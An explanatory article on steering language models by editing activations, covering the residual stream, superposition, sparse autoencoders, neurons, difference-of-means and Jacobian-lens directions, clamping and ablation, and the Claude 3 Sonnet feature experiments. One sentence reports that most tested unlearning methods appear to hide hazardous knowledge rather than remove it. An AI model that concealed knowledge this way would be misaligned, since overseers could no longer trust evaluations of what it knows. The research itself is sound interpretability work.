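# Steering a language model by amplifying or suppressing its internal features

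## Activations, features and the idea of steering

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. To do this, it computes many intermediate numbers, and steering means editing some of them while the model runs to change what it writes. For example, an engineer can find a pattern in these numbers that represents a concept, such as a famous bridge, and strengthen or weaken it so that the model mentions the bridge more or less often. Some people also use the word "steering" for clever prompting, but *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses it only for inserting vectors into the running computation without changing the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training.

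Researchers have studied steering finished models at some length. A far less tested proposal is to make the same kind of edit during training, at intermediate checkpoints, in the hope of skewing the model's knowledge towards chosen subjects. Whether this is plausible depends on what an edit to the activations can affect.

### One token's way through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Before the first layer, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words), and the model looks up each token's embedding, a vector of *d* numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives *d* as hundreds for small models and up to tens of thousands for large ones.

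Take the unfinished sentence "The bar closes at" and follow its last token. The embedding of "at" is the same in every sentence and carries nothing about bars. In each layer, attention first copies information from the vectors of earlier tokens, so that the vector for "at" can pick up that something is closing. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside the layer, then works on each token's vector separately. Neither component replaces the vector. Each computes an output from it and adds that output back in, and the running total is the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, the stream after layer *i* is

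$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}, \qquad r^{(0)} = e,$$

where *e* is the embedding, *a* the output of attention and *m* the output of the MLP. The list of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer is an activation, and the activations in the residual stream are the usual target of steering.

After the last layer, the model compares the final vector *r* with a stored vector $u_y$ for every token *y* in its vocabulary. The inner product of the two is that token's score, or logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities (leaving aside a rescaling step):

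$$P(y) = \frac{\exp(r \cdot u_y)}{\sum_{y'} \exp(r \cdot u_{y'})}.$$

The model picks a token, perhaps "4" or "midnight", appends it to the text and goes through the whole procedure again.

This design is convenient for steering because layers change the residual stream only by adding to it. Elhage and colleagues stress that the stream does no processing of its own. Whatever a layer writes there stays until a later layer cancels it. If an engineer adds a vector at layer 20, layer 21 and every later layer can read it just as they read what the model itself wrote. Through attention, the vector can also reach later tokens, but never earlier ones. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the word "bar". At that word, a model cannot yet tell whether the sentence is "The bar closes at 4" or "The bar is made of metal".

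### Concepts as directions

A vector of *d* numbers is also an arrow in *d*-dimensional space, with a direction and a length. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature, meaning a property of the text such as its topic or its mood, has a direction of its own in activation space, and that the length along this direction gives the feature's intensity. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, whose version made the term popular, write the activation as a sum. With $z_i$ for the intensity of feature *i* and $a_i$ for its direction,

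$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + z_3 a_3 + \dots$$

The standard example comes from older word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". If the hypothesis is right, it more or less implies that steering should work. A passage about a bridge increases the activation along the bridge direction, so increasing it artificially should make the model continue as though the passage had been about a bridge.

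Researchers dispute how much of this is true, and the dispute is partly about wording. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong version, on which every feature a network uses has a direction, from a weak one, on which some do. The strong version has counterexamples. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), for instance, found that the days of the week are arranged in a circle. The weak version is so loose that hardly anything could refute it. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity is meaningful only if it specifies the model, layer, feature definition and dataset. One of their examples is a small model trained on the board game Othello. Simple linear detectors recovered whether a square held a black or a white piece only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, but accuracy reached 99 per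 cent when researchers tested instead for whether the piece belonged to the player to move or to the opponent.

Steering requires only the weak version, since it needs one particular feature to be a direction in one particular place. It also requires that adding a vector will change the concept, which is a separate claim from a linear detector being able to find the concept in the activations. According to the survey, the proofs connecting the two claims cover only the last layer of a model, whereas steering for sentiment, for example, has worked best in the middle layers.

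According to the superposition hypothesis, models also represent more features than they have dimensions. A space of *d* dimensions can hold only *d* directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all the features were common, the network represented only the two most important, but when they were rare, it represented additional features in directions that weren't at right angles, which caused some interference between them.

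Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out how far this can go. Suppose that at most *k* of *m* features are present in any one text, and that a detector $b_i$ for each feature must recover its intensity by a simple inner product, within a fixed error. Then a number of dimensions proportional to $k^2 \log m$ is enough, so that the number of features can grow exponentially with *d*. Their analysis also shows where the confusion comes from. The detector's reading for feature *i* is

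$$\hat{z}_i = b_i \cdot x = \sum_j z_j \,(b_i \cdot a_j),$$

which includes a small contribution from every other feature *j* whose direction is not perpendicular to $b_i$. For steering this has an awkward consequence. Adding $\alpha$ times the direction $a_j$ changes the reading of feature *i* by $\alpha\,(b_i \cdot a_j)$, so a harder push on the bridge also pushes harder on everything that overlaps with it. This is one route to an off-target effect, a change in behaviour that nobody intended. Overlap can also spoil the direction itself: *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction estimated from a limited set of examples may pick up other features that happened to occur alongside the intended one.

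### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of many overlapping directions, someone has to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to do this without labels. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied it to a one-layer transformer. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic then scaled it up to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, as Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, describe. The first half of the network, the encoder, takes an activation *x* and computes a value for each of its features:

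$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i).$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activation from those values:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, w^{\text{dec}}_i.$$

Training adjusts all the vectors and biases to make the following loss small, on average over many activations:

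$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|w^{\text{dec}}_i\|.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. The second term includes the length of each decoder vector because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty without using fewer features, by shrinking every $f_i$ and stretching every decoder vector to match.

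The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One of the 34 million responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, a respectable share that still leaves out a good deal. About 65 per cent of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. An SAE gives a partial list of directions, so a concept's absence from it is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

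Each SAE feature comes with two vectors, and the feature direction is the decoder vector, scaled to length one. The encoder vector has to detect the feature without responding to others that overlap with it, which can tilt it well away from what the feature contributes to the activation. Garg and colleagues illustrate the difference with a "cat" feature and a "happy" feature. To use invented numbers in two dimensions, suppose a cat contributes (1, 0) and happiness contributes (0.6, 0.8). A cat detector that doesn't respond to happiness must be perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), which makes it (1, −0.75). The happiness detector is likewise (0, 1.25). Adding the cat contribution to an activation raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves the happiness reading unchanged. Adding the cat detector instead raises the cat reading by about 1.56 but lowers the happiness reading by about 0.94. The detectors can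 be perfect here because there are only two features in two dimensions. With more features than dimensions, they cannot all be perfect, and adding even a good decoder vector will change the reading of some other feature.

### Neurons

The model also has built-in units that can be found without a second network. An MLP neuron is one of the hidden units inside a layer's MLP, and a layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the incoming vector. It then adds that number times a fixed output vector to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, identify this output vector as the neuron's column in the MLP's last weight matrix, the "down projection". They describe a neuron as a steering vector that the context switches on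 and off.

For some years, most interpretability researchers thought individual neurons responded to too many unrelated things to be useful. Bricken and colleagues reported one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and superposition offered an explanation for such mixtures. Some researchers now dispute this view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately, and argues that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined neurons' outputs as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the name "John" both in text about the Gospels and in text about John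 the Ripper, a password-cracking program, so its triggers are unrelated but its output is coherent. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Some evidence suggests that a model relies mostly on relatively few of its neurons to process any one token. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they targeted in one model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. The number of neurons needed can still be large. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise in loss across 23 open models and found that the smallest Gemma 3 model needs about 14,000 neurons per token and the largest about 286,000. These counts do not show whether each neuron has a single meaning, so Cammarata's 90 per cent remains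 a rough estimate that others have yet to check.

Clean neurons would not eliminate the overlap problem, because most steering takes place in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, still expects something like superposition there, where the need for compression is greater.

### Talking about bridges and knowing about them

When Templeton and colleagues amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's answers drifted towards the bridge. A model steered to mention the bridge in every answer has learned nothing new about bridges. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the common form of the edit as a bias added to the residual stream, with the model's parameters unchanged. If those parameters did not encode the year the bridge opened, a vector that represents "Golden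 Gate Bridge" will not supply it. The edit may well bring out facts that the model would otherwise have omitted, and might even slightly improve its score on a bridge quiz, but those facts were already in the weights.

Topic preference is how readily a model brings up a topic, regardless of how much it knows about it. Knowledge distribution is how the model's knowledge is spread across subjects. Counting mentions of bridges measures topic preference, but measuring knowledge distribution requires asking the model questions with known answers while steering is switched off. A model may also know a subject thoroughly but never mention it. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to delete hazardous knowledge, appear to hide it instead.

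Changing what a model knows means changing its weights, which is what training does. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning is further, usually much shorter, training on narrower material. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training. Unlike ordinary steering, the proposal to skew a model's knowledge by editing features at checkpoints therefore requires the edit to change how later training updates the weights, and that change must last after the edit stops.

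To steer a finished model, an engineer chooses a direction, from an SAE, a neuron or a set of contrasting example texts, and applies it to the activations at one or more layers while the model generates text. The strength has to be adjusted for each case, because an edit that is too weak has no visible effect and one that is too strong damages the writing. The engineer then measures the intended change and any side effects, though checks for side effects are uneven in practice. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) notes that AxBench, a benchmark with 500 steering targets, checks for off-target effects only in fluency and instruction following.

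## Choosing a direction that stands for the topic

An engineer who wants a model to talk about bridges needs a direction to amplify. It can come from texts about bridges, a sparse autoencoder, one of the model's neurons or the word "bridge". These sources require different amounts of computation and preparation, and any of them can yield a direction that is active on text about bridges but barely affects what the model writes.

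### Averaging over contrasting texts

The most established method, according to *Selective Steering* (2026), is the difference of means. The engineer collects some texts in which the topic is present and some in which it is absent, runs them all through the model, and records one activation per text at a chosen layer. Averaging each group and subtracting gives the direction, which the engineer then scales to length one:

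$$d = \mu_{\text{with}} - \mu_{\text{without}}, \qquad \hat{d} = \frac{d}{\|d\|}.$$

Suppose activations had only three dimensions. Three passages about bridges produce the activations (4, 1, 2), (5, 3, 2) and (3, 2, 2), with a mean of (4, 2, 2). Three passages about other things produce (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (2, 3, 2), with a mean of (1, 2, 1). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives (3, 0, 1), which has a length of about 3.16. Dividing by that length gives the unit direction, about (0.95, 0, 0.32).

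The second number ranged from 1 to 3 in both groups, for reasons unrelated to bridges, and averaging removed that variation. The difference in the third number remained. If that number tracks the tone of a travel guide, and all the bridge passages came from travel guides, the direction is partly a travel-guide direction. Adding 6 times the unit vector raises the first number by 5.7 and the third by 1.9, so the model would write about bridges and sound a bit like a brochure. Choosing better texts fixes this. If the other passages had come from travel guides too, their mean might have been (1, 2, 2) and the difference (3, 0, 0).

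Activation addition, an early version of the method, uses a single pair of prompts. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), the engineer subtracts one prompt's activation from the other's and adds the result at one token position during generation. Using the first passage from each group above would give (3, −1, 2), but much of this vector would come from incidental differences between the two texts. Contrastive activation addition averages the differences over many pairs instead. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* builds its pairs from multiple-choice questions. Both texts in a pair contain the same question, one followed by the answer that matches the target behaviour and the other by the answer that doesn't. Since the texts differ only in the answer, subtraction cancels nearly everything else.

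Computing the direction takes one run of the model per text and no training, so most of the work is in choosing the texts. In one recent case, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was asked to improve a small Qwen model's mathematics and noticed that Qwen kept getting stuck in loops. Astra wrote short synthetic pairs of texts, one with repetition and one without, and used them to build a direction for looping. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) reports that this worked substantially better than building the direction from Qwen's real outputs, perhaps because the synthetic pairs differed in little besides the repetition.

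### Looking up a feature in a sparse autoencoder

If someone has already trained an SAE on the model, the engineer may be able to look up a feature for the topic. Neuronpedia, a public website for interpretability data, lets users search over 50 million features and other vectors. They can search the features' written explanations, or run a text through the model and list the features that respond most. This takes minutes, whereas training a new SAE is a much larger job.

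The explanations usually come from a language model that has seen the texts on which a feature fires, so they can be wrong or too narrow. A more careful way is to run two sets of texts through the SAE, as for a difference of means, and compare them feature by feature. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) gives the formula of one such method, SDCV. With *m* for a feature's mean value on a set of texts and *v* for its variance there, the feature's score is

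$$\text{score} = \frac{|m_{\text{with}} - m_{\text{without}}|}{v_{\text{with}} + v_{\text{without}}}.$$

Suppose one feature averages 5 on bridge texts and 1 on the rest, with a variance of 4 on each set. Its score is (5 − 1)/(4 + 4) = 0.5. Another feature averages 2 and 0, with a variance of 0.5 on each set, so its score is (2 − 0)/(0.5 + 0.5) = 2. The formula can rank a feature with weaker activations higher if they vary less within each set.

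An engineer can also keep several features. A method called SAE-CAA subtracts the mean SAE activations of the two sets, keeps the few largest positive and negative differences, and builds the steering vector from those alone. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several tasks and steering methods, that choosing features only by their statistical scores gives worse steering than the SAE allows. SAEs often split one concept over several features, and the features close to the direction of a linear detector trained for the concept tended to steer about equally well.

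### Using a neuron or a word

A neuron's output vector is already a column in the model's weights, so it doesn't need to be computed. The engineer still has to find the right neuron and get its sign right. Both can be difficult, as with the neuron mentioned earlier that promotes "John" in a Llama model. Shone and Dunlap note that its automated description, which covers only what activates it, does not mention John, so a search for the name would miss it. The neuron also promotes "John" when its activation is negative, which means the model subtracts the output vector. An engineer who added the vector instead would steer the model away from "John".

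The remaining source is the model's vocabulary. The model stores a vector $u_y$ for each token *y* and uses it to score that token at the end of the model. An older tool, the logit lens, compares $u_y$ with vectors from earlier layers as though they came from the final layer. This fails where later layers change how the model represents things. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by researchers at Anthropic, introduces a correction called the Jacobian lens.

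A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one vector affect another. If an engineer adds a small vector $\delta$ at layer $\ell$, the final vector changes by roughly $J_\ell\,\delta$. The researchers compute this matrix for the current and all later positions in a text and average it over 1,000 prompts. The average captures what a vector generally disposes the model to say, whereas the matrix for a single prompt would also reflect how that prompt happens to use the concept. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the score of token *y* then changes by

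$$u_y \cdot (J_\ell\,\delta) = (J_\ell^{\top} u_y) \cdot \delta,$$

so the direction at layer $\ell$ that most increases the score is $v_y = J_\ell^{\top} u_y$. In two dimensions, suppose that the later layers turn (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 0) into (0, 2), and that the vector for "bridge" is (1, 0). The logit lens would have the engineer add (1, 0), which ends up as (0, 2) and does nothing for "bridge". The Jacobian lens gives (0, 1), which ends up as (1, 0) and raises its score by 1.

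The averaging takes a lot of computation, but only once per model, and the *jacobian lens* repository has ready-made lenses for some open models. After that, computing a direction takes one matrix multiplication and no example texts. Makwana (2026), in *Extracting Steering Vectors from the J Space*, built directions from a couple of tokens each for the small model Qwen3-1.7B. They worked well for simple behaviours such as writing in capitals, but were brittle and prone to producing hallucinations for behaviours that a few words cannot express. The basic lens also covers only concepts that are single tokens, such as "bridge" rather than "Golden Gate Bridge". Its readings in roughly the first third of a model are mostly noise.

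### Detecting a topic and causing talk of it

Difference-of-means vectors and labelled SAE features are both derived from the model's internal activity as it reads about the topic, but steering requires a direction that affects what the model writes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured how often SAE features that respond to what the model reads also affect what it writes, using SAEs for two versions of Google's open model Gemma 2.

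The input score measures whether an SAE feature fires on the same tokens that it favours as output. Applying the logit lens to the feature's decoder vector gives the 20 tokens it favours most. The token on which the feature fires most is then taken from each of up to 100 sentences that activate it strongly. The input score is the share of these tokens that also appear in the list of 20.

The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model produce the listed tokens. They gave the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and increased the feature's value by ten times the largest feature activation present. Then they took the listed token with the best rank among the model's predictions and computed

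$$P = \left(1 - \frac{\text{rank}}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{amplified}} - P_{\text{normal}},$$

where *p* is the token's probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Since vocabularies are very large, the bracket is close to 1 for any token near the top, and the score is in effect the probability that amplification gives to the feature's favourite word.

One feature in layer 8 fires on "primary" and favours the same word, which gives it an input score of 0.82, but its output score is nearly zero. At moderate strengths it did not steer the text, and at a high strength the model repeated "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and at a suitable strength the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. High input scores were common in the first half of the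 model and high output scores in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both. Few features scored high on both, and those were often awkward to steer with. One whose top token was "contact" made the model write "lenses" over and over.

About 60 per cent of the features had an output score below 0.01. Discarding them raised the average number of listed tokens in a short generated text by about 0.4, from between 0.5 and 0.6. Raising the threshold to 0.9 brought the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. This test is partly circular, because the same list of tokens defines both the output score and the measure of success.

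A better test used AxBench, where a language model judges the steered text on a scale from 0 to 2. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average from 0.293 to 0.546 (about 1.9 times) at layer 20 of the larger Gemma, and from 0.387 to 0.470 (about 1.2 times) at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a larger, two- to threefold improvement, but they measure it against the lower scores AxBench had published for SAEs. The filtered averages also omit every topic whose feature fell below the threshold, and steering toward those topics requires another feature or another method.

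The gap between detecting a concept and causing it also appears outside SAEs. *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) compared ways of building a direction from the same contrasts, such as "she" against "he" in one sentence, over 15 tasks and ten models. The usual difference of means uses activations from a model that has already read "she" or "he". The paper's alternative stops just before that word and computes a gradient, which describes how a small change to the activation would make each word more or less likely. Averaged activations were best at detecting the concept, while averaged gradients were best at changing the model's behaviour. This makes sense, since steering has to act before the model writes the word. The strongest version used gradients with respect to the weights and then edited the weights, but gradients with respect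 to activations gave most of the same benefit. They require a backward pass for each example, which takes more compute than just running the model.

All these tests of a direction's effect measure topic preference or something close to it, and none of them measures knowledge.

### Interpretable features and useful ones

Researchers often judge an SAE by how easily people or language models can describe its features. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs that do well on this measure are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. To score interpretability, they had a language model write a description of a feature from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering as in AxBench, on 100 features from each SAE.

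They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau. This is the share of the 4,005 pairs of SAEs in which the more interpretable SAE also steers better, minus the share in which it steers worse, so it runs from −1 to 1. The result was 0.298, which means that the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs. Tau was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which have about 50 active features per token, and indistinguishable from zero among those with 320 or more. Each data point is the average for a whole SAE, so the study does not directly show whether a clearly described feature steers better than its neighbours in the same SAE.

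They also proposed an alternative to the output score. It measures how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its next token, where confidence is the negative average log-probability of the *k* likeliest tokens:

$$C_k = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log p_j, \qquad \Delta C_k = C_k^{\text{amplified}} - C_k^{\text{normal}}.$$

The best setting was *k* = 1, which uses only the top token. If that token's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, $C_1$ falls from 0.69 to 0.11, a change of −0.59. Large changes in either direction mark a feature as promising. The average steering scores, again out of 2, were as follows.

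| Selection of features | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The new criterion therefore beat the output score by about 41, 37 and 13 per cent. The paper's headline figure of 52.52 per cent is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection, which makes the advantage look larger. The output score did better in three of the 15 combinations of model and SAE design. Wang and colleagues also sorted features into tiers by the size of the change, tested steering with each tier and kept the best one for each SAE, so some of the gain may come from choosing the tier after seeing the results.

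Among features selected this way, the link with interpretability almost disappeared (tau = 0.08). A large change in confidence shows that a feature strongly affects the output, but the criterion doesn't depend on the topic, so the engineer still has to check that the effect concerns bridges.

### Following a feature's connections

Features in the middle of a model mostly affect the output through later features. A list of the tokens a feature favours cannot show these indirect effects. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a preliminary report in Anthropic's May 2026 interpretability update, therefore examines a feature's connections to later features. It ranks these connections by weight, adjusted for how often the two features are active together in ordinary text. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which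 is related to the SAE and imitates the model's MLPs.

Two features in their example both fire on the word "green" and favour green-related tokens. When the researchers asked for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer from green to red, while suppressing the second had no effect. The first feature connects to later features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green". The second connects to features for hexadecimal colour codes, so they tested it with a question about those codes. When they asked for the hex value of green and suppressed the second feature, the model gave the code for blue.

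They then tried the idea on ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. A strong language model, Claude Opus 4.7, ranked the candidates in each group. A score of 0 means that it always put the right feature first, and guessing would give 0.5. When it saw only the texts that activate each feature, which are the usual evidence about a feature, it scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the favoured tokens brought the score to 0.446, and adding the connections as well brought it to 0.355. In a group of four, the change from 0.457 to 0.355 moves the right feature from an average position of about 2.4 to about 2.1. The improvement is modest, and the sample is tiny.

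### Neurons against trained methods

Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons, based on the passages that activate each neuron, its automated description, and the tokens that the Jacobian lens associates with its output. In the open-weight models they tested, the output vectors of these neurons steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did, without a dictionary of features or labelled examples. For detecting harmful text, the neurons usually performed worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

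If this holds up, it removes much of the reason to train an SAE just to steer a model. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so an engineer may not have to steer at the neuron's own layer.

### How well AI agents choose

Searching through thousands of features is tedious, which makes it a natural task for an AI agent. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) tested ten agents on 20 topics each, including Portuguese, cats and tax filing. For each topic, an agent had to find the feature that best represented it among 131,072 SAE features in one layer of a Gemma model. The agent could write its own texts and see which features they activated. The researchers compared its choice with a feature that human experts had selected.

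The best agent at telling the topic apart from similar texts scored 92.91 out of 100, close to the experts' 98.92. The best agent at steering scored 31.47 and the experts scored 57.75, even though the comparison may have favored the agents, since the researchers tuned the steering strength for the agents' features and used a fixed strength for the experts'.

The agents tested some candidates well. Claude Opus 5 rejected a feature for "cat" that responded to sentences about cats after finding that it also responded to "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". But for Portuguese, the same agent submitted a feature that was more active on its English text (4.50) than on its Portuguese text (3.81), and steering with it had no effect. GPT-5.6 Sol's feature for Portuguese responded only weakly to the language, yet it steered slightly better than the experts' choice, scoring 88.8 against 85.0.

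Tan and colleagues conclude that agents lag in finding features with a causal effect. This is at least partly because the agents could measure activations but could not steer the model during the search, whereas some of the expert features came from public steering presets. Agents would probably do better if they could amplify each candidate feature once, as the output score requires.

### Matching the method to the job

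For a broad topic in a model without an SAE, a difference of means over carefully matched texts is the sensible first choice. It also works for things that are easier to show than to name, such as a tone of voice. Averaged gradients are worth the extra computation when the contrast is a choice between particular words. An SAE or a Jacobian lens is fitted to one set of weights, so a difference of means probably takes the least computation to redo across a series of training checkpoints.

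If the model has a public SAE, searching its labels is quicker, as long as the engineer tests several candidate features and keeps those that bring up the topic when amplified. Later layers are better places to look. If an open model has neuron descriptions but no SAE, the engineer can search those descriptions in a similar way. The Jacobian lens is suitable when one or two words capture the topic and someone has already published a lens for the model.

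A candidate direction from any of these sources needs to be tested on generated text at the strength the engineer plans to use, because its effect can change with strength. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths.

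## Adding, clamping and removing a feature

Once an engineer has a direction, there are three basic ways to use it: add a fixed amount of it to the activation, set the activation's value along it to a chosen number, or remove it. Write *h* for the activation and *v* for the direction, scaled to length one. The activation's current value along the direction is the inner product $v \cdot h$, and the three operations are

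$$\text{adding:}\quad h' = h + \alpha v$$

$$\text{clamping:}\quad h' = h + (c - v \cdot h)\,v$$

$$\text{ablating:}\quad h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Here $\alpha$ is the multiplier and *c* the target value. Ablating is the same as clamping to zero.

If a feature has the direction *v* = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the activation is *h* = (2, 1, 3), the feature's current value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

- Adding 5 units of *v* means adding (3, 4, 0), which gives (5, 5, 3). The value along *v* is now 7.
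- Clamping to 5 requires only 3 more units, or (1.8, 2.4, 0), which gives (3.8, 3.4, 3).
- Ablating subtracts the 2 units already there, or (1.2, 1.6, 0), which gives (0.8, −0.6, 3).

The third number never changes, because *v* has no component there.

Adding and clamping differ more when the concept is already present. Suppose another token has the activation (6, 3, 1), with a value of 6 along *v*. Adding 5 raises the value to 11, whereas clamping to 5 lowers it by 1. Adding 5 twice raises the value by 10, but clamping to 5 a second time changes nothing. Clamping also erases the differences between tokens along *v*, which matters if training continues with the clamp in place.

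### Clamping through a sparse autoencoder

With an SAE, the engineer clamps a feature's value as the encoder computes it. Templeton and colleagues do this as follows, for a feature *k* and an activation *x*:

1. Run the encoder to get all the feature values $f_i(x)$, and the decoder to get the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.
2. Compute the reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, and set it aside.
3. Replace $f_k(x)$ with the target value *c* and leave the other features alone.
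4. Run the decoder again on the altered values.
5. Add the error from step 2 back in, and pass the result on to the next layer.

Step 5 is needed because the SAE reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly. In Claude 3 Sonnet, passing on only the reconstruction could discard about a third of the variance at every token. The model would then behave differently even if nobody had changed a feature, so the engineer couldn't tell the effect of changing a feature from the effect of the discarded variance.

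Putting the error back also makes most of the procedure cancel out. The decoder is a sum, so changing one value changes its output by that feature's decoder vector alone:

$$\tilde{x} = \hat{x} + (c - f_k(x))\,w^{\text{dec}}_k.$$

Adding the error gives

$$x' = \tilde{x} + (x - \hat{x}) = x + (c - f_k(x))\,w^{\text{dec}}_k.$$

Clamping an SAE feature to a target value *c* adds a multiple of the feature's decoder vector to the model's activations. The multiplier is *c* minus the feature's current value, $f_k(x)$, so it depends on the input. It equals *c* when the feature is off and zero when the feature is already at *c*. In practice, the engineer can compute only $f_k(x)$, without running the decoder.

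This has the same form as the clamp on *h* above, but $f_k(x)$ need not equal $v \cdot h$, because the encoder tends to discount overlapping features. Suppose it assigns only 1 of the 2 units in the worked example to the bridge feature and the other to a San Francisco feature. Clamping the bridge feature to 5 then adds 4 units, giving (4.4, 4.2, 3). Setting it to zero removes only 1 unit, giving (1.4, 0.2, 3), which still has 1 unit along *v*, so an SAE ablation can leave part of the direction in place.

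The encoder never outputs a negative value, but the engineer can still clamp a feature to one. On a text where the feature is off, ablating it does nothing, while clamping it to −5 subtracts 5 times its decoder vector.

### The Claude 3 Sonnet experiments

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues made SAE steering widely known with experiments that clamped features in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet at every token position. They measured strength in multiples of the largest value each feature had reached on the SAE's training data. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum made the model describe itself as the bridge. Clamping a transit infrastructure feature to 5 times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have.

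In two experiments with computer code, steering changed more than the topic of the model's output. One feature fires on many kinds of programming error, including misspelled variable names and division by zero. When it was clamped to 3 times its maximum, the model responded to correct code for adding two numbers with an error message. When it was clamped to −5 times its maximum, the model responded to code with a misspelled variable with the output of the correct program. When the prompt also ended with a marker for a new line of code, the model rewrote the function without the mistake, although this depended on the details of the prompt.

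The other feature fires on functions that perform addition, including those that do so by calling another function. Templeton and colleagues showed the model a function that multiplies its two inputs and asked for the result with 1 and 2. Without steering, the model answered 2. With the addition feature set to 5 times its maximum, it answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum. The edit changed how the model interpreted the code, presumably without erasing what it had learned about multiplication.

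The researchers usually tried strengths between −10 and 10. At ±100, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. Interesting effects generally required values beyond any seen in the training data. The researchers suspect this is because a feature normally fires alongside several related ones, while the experiment raises it alone.

Clamping a feature to ten times its ordinary maximum is nearly the same as adding a constant of that size. If *m* is the ordinary maximum, the feature's current value lies between 0 and *m*, so clamping it to 10*m* adds between 9*m* and 10*m*. The bridge experiment, which clamped at this strength, is therefore little evidence that clamping works better than adding.

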